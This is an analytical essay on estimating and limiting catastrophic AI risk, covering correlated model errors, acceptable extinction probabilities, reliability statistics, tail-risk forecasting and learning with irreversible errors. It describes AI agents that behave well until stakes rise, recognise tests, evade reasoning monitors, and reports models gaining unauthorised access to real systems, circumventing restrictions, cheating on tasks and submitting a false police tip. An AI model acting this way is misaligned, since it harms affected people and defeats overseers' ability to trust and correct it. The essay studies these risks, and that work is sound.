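Suppose 1,000 AI agents each have a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year. On average, one fails each year. If the failures are independent, there is a 37% chance that none fails, and the chance that all of them fail is one in 10^3000. If the agents are identical copies that fail under the same conditions, there is a 99.9% chance that none fails and a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is still one failure a year, and in most years the identical agents would have fewer failures than the independent ones. But when they failed, no agent would be left to help repair the damage.

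Correlation also weakens checks. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of betrayals. If a second monitor is equally good and makes independent mistakes, both will miss only one betrayal in 10,000. But if the second misses half of the betrayals that the first misses, both will miss one in 200. Adding more monitors of the same kind might then do little to lower the risk further.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how often different AI models make the same mistakes. They compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and 349 models' answers to another 12,032. In the smaller group, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the larger group, the figures were 42% and 13%.

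Models from the same company tended to agree more on their mistakes, but more accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues mention that Goel and colleagues, using a different measure of similarity, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Wenger and Kenett found that language models' answers to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's answers do.

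Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 companies that each invited the top quarter of applicants to an interview. When each company ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the companies had ranked applicants at random and independently, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of that gap is reasonable, since companies should agree about applicants who are clearly unsuited to the job.

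These results show that buying models from several companies does not make their errors independent. But they probably overstate the problem for ordinary questions, because people also fall for the same tempting wrong answers, and Kim and colleagues compared the models with random guessing, not with people. Some answer keys may also contain mistakes, so two models that answered correctly could be counted as sharing an error. Giving the same wrong answer is also different from sharing a plan to seize power. The results matter most for monitoring, where they support Kolt's worry about shared failures.

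Human institutions can fail together too. Taleb and colleagues point to the 2008 financial crash, which followed two decades of calm that had hidden how much banks depended on one another. But governments and central banks, which were outside the failing banks, could still step in.

### Whether any chance of total loss is acceptable

Taleb and colleagues think people should refuse any genuine risk of ruin for humanity. Under their version of the precautionary principle, nobody should do something that might cause severe and widespread harm until scientists are nearly certain it is safe, and the people who want to do it have to provide the evidence. They reserve this rule for harm that could spread everywhere and never be undone, so they would not apply it to a small number of nuclear power plants, where an accident would do mostly local damage.

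They argue in part that someone who accepts one small risk of ruin has no reason to refuse the next, so the risks build up until ruin is almost certain. This is a good argument against taking such risks repeatedly, but a weaker one against taking a single risk. People could also limit the total risk they will ever accept, although they would have to stick to that limit.

The rule also requires someone to decide which suspected risks are real. Taleb and colleagues want severe limits on genetically modified crops, but most scientific bodies that have reviewed these crops consider them about as safe as conventional ones.

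At least one scientist reportedly named an acceptable probability of destroying the Earth. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic bomb could heat the air enough to start a nuclear reaction that would spread through the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the laboratory that built the bomb, took this worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. She reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that calculations put it slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive then, so a three in a million chance meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

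Compton may never have used such a threshold. In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Horgan reports that Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work on the bomb, said Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Bethe also said that Compton had not seen his calculations, and he insisted that the reaction was impossible, not just unlikely.

Bethe was right about the physics, but Physics Today notes that in 1942 nobody had yet measured how readily the relevant nuclei would fuse. In an interview for Web of Stories, Teller said that later measurements and calculations had raised his assurance from one in a million to something like one in many trillions.

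Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that wartime secrecy had ruled out outside review of the atmosphere calculation, and compares the calculation with a later mistake by American weapons scientists. In 1954 their Castle Bravo test released three times the energy they had predicted, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

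Such mistakes limit how much anyone can trust a very small calculated probability. Suppose the calculated chance of disaster is one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation contains a serious error and the true chance is one in 1,000. The overall chance is then about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the calculated figure.

A probability that reflects ignorance about a single fact also doesn't build up with repetition. If the air can't burn, a thousand bomb tests are as safe as one in this respect. If each test instead had an independent three-in-a-million chance of igniting the air, a thousand tests would carry a 0.3% risk. AI could pose both kinds of risk. Whether a particular system seeks power may be a single fact about it, but each new system might add a separate risk.

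In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent argues that acceptable risks should be far smaller than the one Buck reported. Some physicists had estimated a risk of less than two in 100 million that a particle collider would create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical kind of matter that might destroy the Earth. Kent responds that this would still allow up to 120 expected deaths. He calculates that matching the usual limits on radiation hazards would require a risk of at most about one in 10^15 a year, even if future generations' lives counted for nothing. He also wants experts with no stake in an experiment to join the debate, and people to agree on an acceptable limit well before anyone plans to run the experiment.

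Compton's reported threshold is about three billion times as high as Kent's yearly limit. The difference may partly reflect how much each man thought would be lost by refusing the risk. Compton feared that Germany would build the bomb first, while postponing a collider experiment mostly delays scientific knowledge. With superhuman AI, the losses from refusing could be very large.

### Weighing extinction against wealth and longer lives

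*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) compares the chance of human extinction with what AI might add to people's wealth. In its simplest model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing it is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of yearly consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so people should use the AI. As they get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives, and a year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption. They should stop once a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption.

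How soon this happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. People should then use the AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times as rich but carries a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, consumption can raise well-being only up to a limit. People should then stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they shouldn't use the AI at all in either case.

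Jones made up the yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off, so these results are not estimates of how much risk people should take. In a second model the whole risk comes at once, when people first use the AI. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting in return for three different benefits:

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
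|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. But halving the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in the model, justifies a risk of more than one in four, because longer lives do not lose their value the way extra consumption does. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who wanted to survive would accept a higher risk.

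Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the deaths that delay would cause at the centre of the argument. About 170,000 people die every day. He supposes that without superintelligence people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that with it they could keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, which would give them about 1,400. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

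(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. Bostrom therefore rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation.

A patient may also wait for a better surgeon. In Bostrom's basic model of delay, people should wait until the chance of catastrophe has fallen to

P = (m_0 − m_1) / (m_0 + r)

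Here m_0 is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m_1 is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, P is about 19%. At that level of risk, another year of work would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about the same share of people would lose their chance of a longer life by dying first. Someone who starts with a 50% risk should wait about nine years. If safety work halves the risk every year, P is only 3.4%, and the wait is about four years.

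Bostrom's calculation is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that waiting does no harm, but it counts only people who are alive now. Bostrom mentions his earlier work, which also counted possible future generations and found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom answered that he was examining one part of a larger moral question and would not endorse this view all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favoring speed and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

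Another problem is that Jones and Bostrom both treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Each person's chance of dying is 10% in both cases. But if 800 million people died, more than seven billion would remain to find out what went wrong and stop it from happening again. Jones notes that many people don't consider these risks equal, and that agreeing with them would mean accepting less risk.

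The life-expectancy calculation also treats failure as extinction, but people could survive an unrecoverable failure. Bostrom observes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, and concludes that the highest acceptable chance of creating one could be even higher than 97%. But people who lived for centuries under an AI they could not correct or remove would still have lost something. The calculation could account for this by valuing those years less, but somebody would have to decide how much less.

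### When refusing is also risky

Critics of precaution say that a ban on every risk of ruin would forbid everything. Taleb and colleagues make this objection harder to answer by calling the harm from ruin infinite. Any chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite gain, so an action with even a tiny chance of causing extinction must be wrong. But if doing nothing also carries some chance of extinction, its expected loss is infinite too, and comparing expected losses can't show which choice is better.

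Taleb and colleagues reply that most everyday risks don't count. If someone dies crossing the road, the accident doesn't spread to other people, who may learn to be more careful. They also think some risks to the whole planet are practically zero, because life has survived natural variations for billions of years. This answers the objection for walking to work, but not for nuclear weapons, which have existed only since 1945. For such threats, they would rather remove the source of danger than add a new technology, which might bring its own dangers. Disarmament would fit this advice better than asking a superhuman AI to keep the peace, but governments have not been willing to give up all their nuclear weapons.

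Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that halting technological development is not safe once any dangerous technology exists. Faster development can bring protective technology sooner and make people rich enough to spend more on safety. In their analysis, the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is usually above zero and may be high. This is a good reason not to assume that halting all technological development is safe, but it doesn't show that any particular technology is worth its risks.

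The survival product offers a more useful comparison. Suppose that without superhuman AI, humanity faces a 0.1% yearly risk of ruin from war, engineered diseases and other causes. Delegating to superhuman AI carries a one-off 5% risk of ruin, but if it goes well, the yearly risk falls to 0.01%. Ten years of safety work would reduce the one-off risk to 2%.

| Choice | Chance of surviving 20 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
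|---|---|---|---|
| Never delegate | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| Delegate now | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Delegate after ten years | 97% | 96% | 88% |

A person who cared only about avoiding ruin would refuse to delegate if she planned 20 years ahead, but would delegate after a delay if she planned 100 or more years ahead. Someone who wants to avoid ruin can therefore have reason to accept a one-off risk to escape one that never ends.

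The figures are invented, and changing them can reverse the ranking of the options. If AI did nothing to reduce the other risks, never delegating would be the safest choice over every period. If the ten years brought no progress on safety, waiting would be slightly worse than delegating now over a century. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could push AI development into secret programs or less cooperative countries, which might raise the one-off risk. The result depends heavily on that 5%, and there is no record of past attempts with superhuman AI to base it on.

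## What a good record can prove about rare disasters

Nobody has a record of how superhuman AI behaves, but companies have watched less capable systems carry out enormous numbers of tasks. A long run of good conduct puts an upper limit on how often an agent can be failing, though that limit is higher than most people would guess and holds only if later tasks resemble the earlier ones.

### The rule of three

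Suppose an AI agent completes n tasks without a failure, and each task carries the same independent chance of failure, p. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − p)^n. A statistician who wants 95% confidence rejects every value of p that would have made such a record less than 5% likely. The largest value she can't reject solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

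p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians know this as the rule of three.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate they leave open | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

An agent with 10,000 clean runs may be far better than the table suggests, but someone who knows only its record can't rule out 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Selective publication can make even that limit misleading. If 20 companies each ran 10,000 tests on an agent that failed 0.03% of the time, about one would see no failures. If only that company published its results, its agent would look much safer than the others.

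The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only a share d of failures, the limit rises to 3/(dn). For example, if testers catch one failure in ten, 10,000 runs with no observed failures give a limit of 0.3%.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar result for running time. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, they estimate the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing as t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, it has a one in two chance of lasting another 1,000 and a one in ten chance of lasting another 9,000. For a 99% chance of ten more years without failure, it would first have to run for 990 years without failing.

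### One failure in a billion hours

A commonly quoted requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. A fleet of 1,000 planes that just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test flight software to a similar standard. They considered a program with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, testers would wait about 1.1 million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

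Programs that make decisions rarely but that engineers can test quickly are an exception. If a program makes one decision a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait falls to 16 days. This could help with some AI systems, since a company can run thousands of copies at once on simulated tasks. But somebody also has to judge whether each answer was right, and Butler and Finelli note that this often takes much longer than running the program. Judging an AI's advice to a government on a treaty could take decades.

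Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a military-style command and control system in which the average time between failures grew as engineers removed faults. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Common faults show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

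A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers can't simply add the old program's failure-free hours to the new one's. This is a serious problem for AI, because companies replace their models every few months. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two programs are, so they could not calculate how much of the old record carries over. They also considered a developer whose past products all met a very high standard. If nothing else is known about its methods, the chance that its next product will meet the standard is (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes. After ten safe models in a row, the next would still have a one in 12 chance of being unsafe.

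Very reliable systems do exist. The Bell telephone company's switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Littlewood and Strigini accept this, but claim that nobody could have established such reliability by testing the switches beforehand. A buyer who wants that much confidence before using a system has to get most of it from another source, such as a well-tested theory of how the system works.

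Engineers know that a bridge that holds 100 tons will also hold 50, so they can test it under a heavier load than it will ever carry. This doesn't work for software, because a program can handle a thousand difficult inputs and then fail on an easy one. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but recognizes how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability this way. AI models are harder still to assess, since developers train them instead of writing out their behavior line by line.

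### Acne prescriptions in Utah

For many jobs, a few hundred clean cases are enough to justify looser oversight. On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

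If the first 100 prescriptions are all sound, the error rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three. After 500 sound prescriptions, the upper limit falls to 0.6%, which would mean about 60 errors among the next 10,000 patients. If the physician found two errors among the 500, the upper limit would be about 1.3%.

An error rate of 0.6% is probably acceptable here, though it would be alarming in a system that flies planes. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Most mistakes should result in a rash or acne that doesn't clear up, and the patient can stop using the treatment and see a doctor.

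The short list does more for safety than the record does. Suppose one patient in 10,000 would have a dangerous reaction that the AI failed to foresee. There is a 95% chance that none of the first 500 patients would have it, so the physician would probably not discover the danger before oversight loosened. Utah can accept this risk because the list keeps the worst outcomes fairly mild, including those too rare to show up in 500 cases.

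### An agent that waits for higher stakes

The calculation for Utah assumes that the AI treats the 501st patient the way it treated the first 500, but a dishonest agent might not. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers to warn about superhuman AI, points out that lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether he can be trusted with a billion. A thief might return the ten dollars because it isn't worth stealing and returning it may get him access to more.

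The deterrence formula for coups gives the same result. A betrayal during a test has almost no chance of succeeding, so a disloyal agent behaves as a loyal one would.

How much a clean record reveals about such an agent depends on how often it slips. Suppose an employer thinks there is a 10% chance that her new treasurer is a thief who is waiting for a large sum. She watches him handle small payments:

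| Thief's chance of giving himself away on each payment | Clean payments | Chance that the treasurer is a thief |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 0.07% |
| 1 in a million | 10,000 | 9.9% |
| None | Any number | 10% |

A careless thief would almost certainly give himself away within 500 payments, but a careful one would probably get through 10,000 without a slip. A clean record therefore gives the employer almost no evidence that an employee isn't a careful thief. More capable agents are likely to be more careful, so the same record is weaker evidence about them.

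Employers partly solve this problem by raising the stakes slowly. A treasurer who would steal $10,000 gives himself away before anyone trusts him with a million. This works well when the employer can survive the theft that exposes him. It doesn't help with an agent that waits to misbehave until nobody can stop it, because the employer can't safely test how it behaves in that situation even once.

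### Telling a test from the real thing

An agent can also behave differently when it detects a test, which doesn't require intelligence. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. The guards at Y-12 had a similar advantage in their mock attacks.

AI models increasingly show signs of recognising tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report published with the model in November 2026, reported more such signs than in its predecessor. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). The findings make the model's good results harder to interpret, since testers can't easily tell whether it would behave as well if it thought nobody was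 watching. They don't show that it would behave worse.

Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model that believes it is attacking an imaginary company may do things it would refuse to do to a real one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during hacking exercises. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

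The evidence for this explanation is mixed. One model stopped when it realised that its target was real, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). But Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 continued to take offensive actions after researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was not a simulation, even while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. So a mistaken belief that the exercise was harmless can't fully explain that model's conduct.

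### Records that only survivors keep

Suppose 1,000 companies each hand all their assets to an AI that has a 10% chance of ruining its owner every year. After ten years, about 349 companies are left, and each can truthfully say that its AI has never caused a disaster. An investor who asked only these companies would conclude that the AI was very safe. She could correct her mistake by counting the companies that had disappeared, but nobody would be left to make that correction after a disaster that ended humanity.

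Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) analysed this problem in *Anthropic Shadow*, where "anthropic" refers to the existence of observers and has nothing to do with the AI company. In a simple version of their model, a disaster strikes with probability P during some period, and observers survive it with probability Q. Among the observers who are still there at the end, the share who find the disaster in their past is

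PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If a disaster has a 50% chance of happening and observers have a 10% chance of surviving it, only about 9% of surviving observers will find it in their records. If nobody can survive the disaster, no surviving observer will find it in their records, however likely it was.

Survivorship bias matters only for disasters that few or no observers would survive. It doesn't distort the figures on workplace fraud, since plenty of people remain to count the cases. It also does little to weaken the record on nuclear accidents. An accidental explosion in North Carolina would have left billions of people to report it, so the absence of such explosions is real evidence about safeguards. The absence of an all-out nuclear war is somewhat weaker evidence, because fewer people would have survived to record one. Survivorship bias makes a clean record weaker evidence against a high risk,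 but it doesn't make a high risk more likely than it was before anyone looked at the record.

### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Some researchers try to estimate tail risk, the probability of a very rare and very harmful outcome, before it happens. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested language models on a fairly small number of requests and used the results to predict the worst response to a much larger number. They measured the probability that a model would answer a dangerous request, rather than only recording whether it did. A model that normally refuses to explain how to make chlorine gas may have a one in a million chance of giving a particular harmful answer, and some wordings make that answer much more likely.

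They found that the highest of these probabilities rise fairly regularly as the number of requests grows. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one request in n exceeds. Each time n grows tenfold, −ln Q(n) shrinks by roughly the same factor. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect this pattern.

For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one in a million chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The logarithm of the chance has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 will have about a 0.2% chance, the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%, and the riskiest of a million about 6.5%. A company could therefore predict harmful answers at larger scales even if every answer in its own test was harmless.

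Jones and colleagues based their forecasts on the ten highest probabilities in each test. When they used 900 requests about dangerous chemicals and microbes to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third of all forecasts were too low. They also predicted how likely a model was to choose multiple-choice answers such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown, with an average error of about five percentage points.

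These are good results, but the forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many requests as were tested, and people send popular models billions of requests a day. Jones and colleagues also assumed that later requests would come from the same source as the test requests, but people who want to misuse a model will look for requests that work, and users may give it jobs that nobody tested. A model's answer in a quiz may also differ from what it would do.

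In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 attempts at each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

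Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used a shortcut called importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version of it, collected harmful answers from that version, and corrected for how much less often the original would give them. If the unsafe version produces harmful answers 20% of the time, and the original is 10,000 times less likely to produce each of them, the original's rate is 20% divided by 10,000, or one in 50,000. A tester could estimate this from 500 of the unsafe version's answers, although the original would probably give no harmful answer in 500 tries.

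The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It also showed that a question's wording can greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B had about a one in eight million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, so a tester who tried only that wording would have called the model safe. With the riskiest of 25 paraphrases, the chance was 28%.

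Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs access to a model's internal workings, and that they tried it only on models that answer a single message without reasoning first. It also relies on another AI model to judge which answers are harmful. That model makes mistakes and might not detect harm done by a sufficiently capable system.

A more ambitious proposal would estimate the chance of a catastrophe without producing an example of one. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* suggests looking for structure inside a model that could lead to catastrophic behavior. Suppose a model acts catastrophically only when 20 internal features are all active, and each is active 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the chance is (1/100)^20, or one in 10^40, which is far too rare to find by sampling. But if they share a cause, the chance could be as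 high as 1%, so researchers would need to understand how the features are related.

The proposal is partly meant to detect an AI that pretends to be harmless while it waits for a real opportunity to cause harm. Such an AI will presumably mistake a test for a real opportunity occasionally, even if only once in a trillion times. A harmless AI would almost never produce a complicated catastrophic plan by accident. If researchers could estimate such tiny probabilities even roughly, they might be able to tell the two apart.

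So far this is mostly a hope. The Alignment Research Center reports that its methods have not yet done better than importance sampling, and that nobody knows how to build a reliable detector for catastrophic actions. Without one, researchers can't define the outcomes whose probability they want to estimate. They would also have to describe the situations the AI will meet, including ones in which it could actually seize power, of which they have no sample.

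### What AI agents have done so far

Actual AI agents have far from clean records. The security startup Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) measures how often agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. In early December 2026 the rates were:

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
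| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The two Google models' cheating rates differ almost eightfold, so knowing which company made an agent is not enough to predict how it will behave. The best result shows that developers can make cheating fairly rare, though at 0.8% an agent that did a million such tasks would still cheat about 8,000 times. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, so it might behave worse in ordinary use. With only 25 scenarios, the calculation behind the rule of three shows that a model that never cheated could still cheat in up to 11% of other scenarios of the same kind. Repeating the original 25 would not lower that limit.

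Some agents have also affected people outside the test. In an exercise run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If the institute had stopped after five runs, it would have had about a 31% chance of seeing no such behaviour.

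Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found that these cases had minimal real-world effects and considered them much less serious than the hacking incidents.

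In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, 2026, it filled in the tip form on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description of the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions forbade it to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

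A spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). Anthropic did not find the tip in its logs until September 28, more than ten weeks later, as Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behavior.

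Anthropic's search for hacking incidents also missed one at first. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it overlooked a set in which the model also had internet access. It discovered the omission in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the search found nothing else as serious.

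By the rule of three, 481 million clean transcripts would put the rate of further incidents below about six in a billion. But in most of the transcripts the model had little chance to attack anything, so they are not 481 million trials of the same risk. The bound also holds only if the first scan flagged every serious case and Claude recognised them all. The search is good evidence that no similar break-in went unnoticed in those transcripts, but much weaker evidence about what Claude would do with more power.

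### What each side can infer from small failures

Someone who shares LeCun's optimism can fairly point out that people found, reported and responded to these failures, and that little harm resulted. In the four hacking incidents, Anthropic found that the models kept trying to solve the exercises they were given, never hid what they did, never tried to coordinate with other agents, and sometimes tried to stop. The company has since built a system that blocks attempts to break out of a test environment and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Carelessness and excessive zeal also explain the false tip to the police better than treachery does, since an AI secretly waiting to seize power would have little reason to draw attention to itself.

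Frequent failures can be more useful than a clean record. A company whose agent cheats in 4% of runs can change how it trains the agent and see within a few hundred runs whether the rate has halved. If the rate were one in a million, the company would need millions of runs to detect a halving.

Someone who accepts P4 can reply that developers can't yet make agents reliably respect limits, even when the agents have little to gain by ignoring them. Detection was slow, and in Philadelphia a spam filter, not the company's monitoring, kept the tip from detectives. People could correct the failures partly because the agents couldn't resist correction or didn't try to. The record therefore can't show that people could correct an AI that was able to resist and chose to.

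But the record doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely either. To estimate the rate of large failures from the rate of small ones, we need to know something about how the two are related. Fraud examiners know this because they have investigated thefts of every size and can work out how much of the damage the largest ones do. Nobody has comparable data for AI. Suppose two equally careless systems each misbehave in 1% of their tasks, but one of them would also seize power if it could. Until that system gets a realistic chance, the two records will look the same, and training that cures the carelessness will improve both equally.

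## Learning by trial and error when some errors are final

Developers correct a careless AI agent much as an owner corrects an accountant who overbills, by noticing the failure, changing something and trying again. Learning theory, the mathematics of how a learner improves with experience, gives conditions under which this trial and error works. It also covers what happens when a mistake is final, and how far asking for help can make up for being unable to try again.

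### Regret

Suppose a shop owner can buy from two suppliers. One saves her $100 a day and the other $80, but she doesn't know which is which. If she tries each for ten days and then stays with the better one, she saves $200 less than if she had chosen it from the start. Learning theorists call this gap regret. It averages $2 a day over 100 days, but two cents a day over 10,000. They count a learner as successful if its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds (here, days), so that the average falls towards zero.

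Now suppose one supplier's first delivery would burn down the shop, which earns $500 a day. The owner's regret after the fire is $50,000 over 100 days and $5 million over 10,000 days, so the average stays at $500 a day. The burnt shop is a trap, a state from which the learner can't return to good outcomes.

Most guarantees in learning theory depend on ruling out traps, which are errors the learner can't recover from. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two common ways to do this. Some researchers assume that the world contains no traps. Others divide time into episodes and either return the learner to the start after each one or compare it only with the best possible performance from its current state. By that last standard, a learner that has done irreversible damage still does well if it makes the best of what remains. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain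 MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026) explains that if a learner can get from any state to any other, "mistakes can always be undone". It adds that real systems often break this condition, for instance when a robot goes down a slope too steep to climb back up.

A learner that explores thoroughly enough will usually make an error it can't recover from. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that are guaranteed to eventually act optimally in any world that a computer could simulate. They proved that such an agent is certain to end up either destroyed or so incapacitated that it can no longer destroy itself, unless it has a way to earn nearly perfect rewards forever. To meet the guarantee, the agent has to keep trying everything, because any action it has stopped trying might lead to perfect rewards on the next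 attempt.

As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested the idea, though it bothered him that he might be missing out. Cohen and colleagues likewise think it reasonable for an agent to give up the guarantee and stop exploring.

### When no single decision matters much

In 2021 Paul Christiano described a part of the problem where trial and error should work. He called a setting low-stakes if no handful of decisions matters much, so that people care only about an AI's average behavior over a long time.

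In his formal version, an AI receives inputs x_1, …, x_T and produces outputs y_1, …, y_T. Let U_t(y) be the expected value of the future if the AI gives output y at step t and does what people want at every later step. Let ρ be the largest difference in this value that a single output can make. The delay k is the number of steps before people can use what happened at one step to retrain the AI. The goal is for the AI's total value to stay within

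O(ρk√T)

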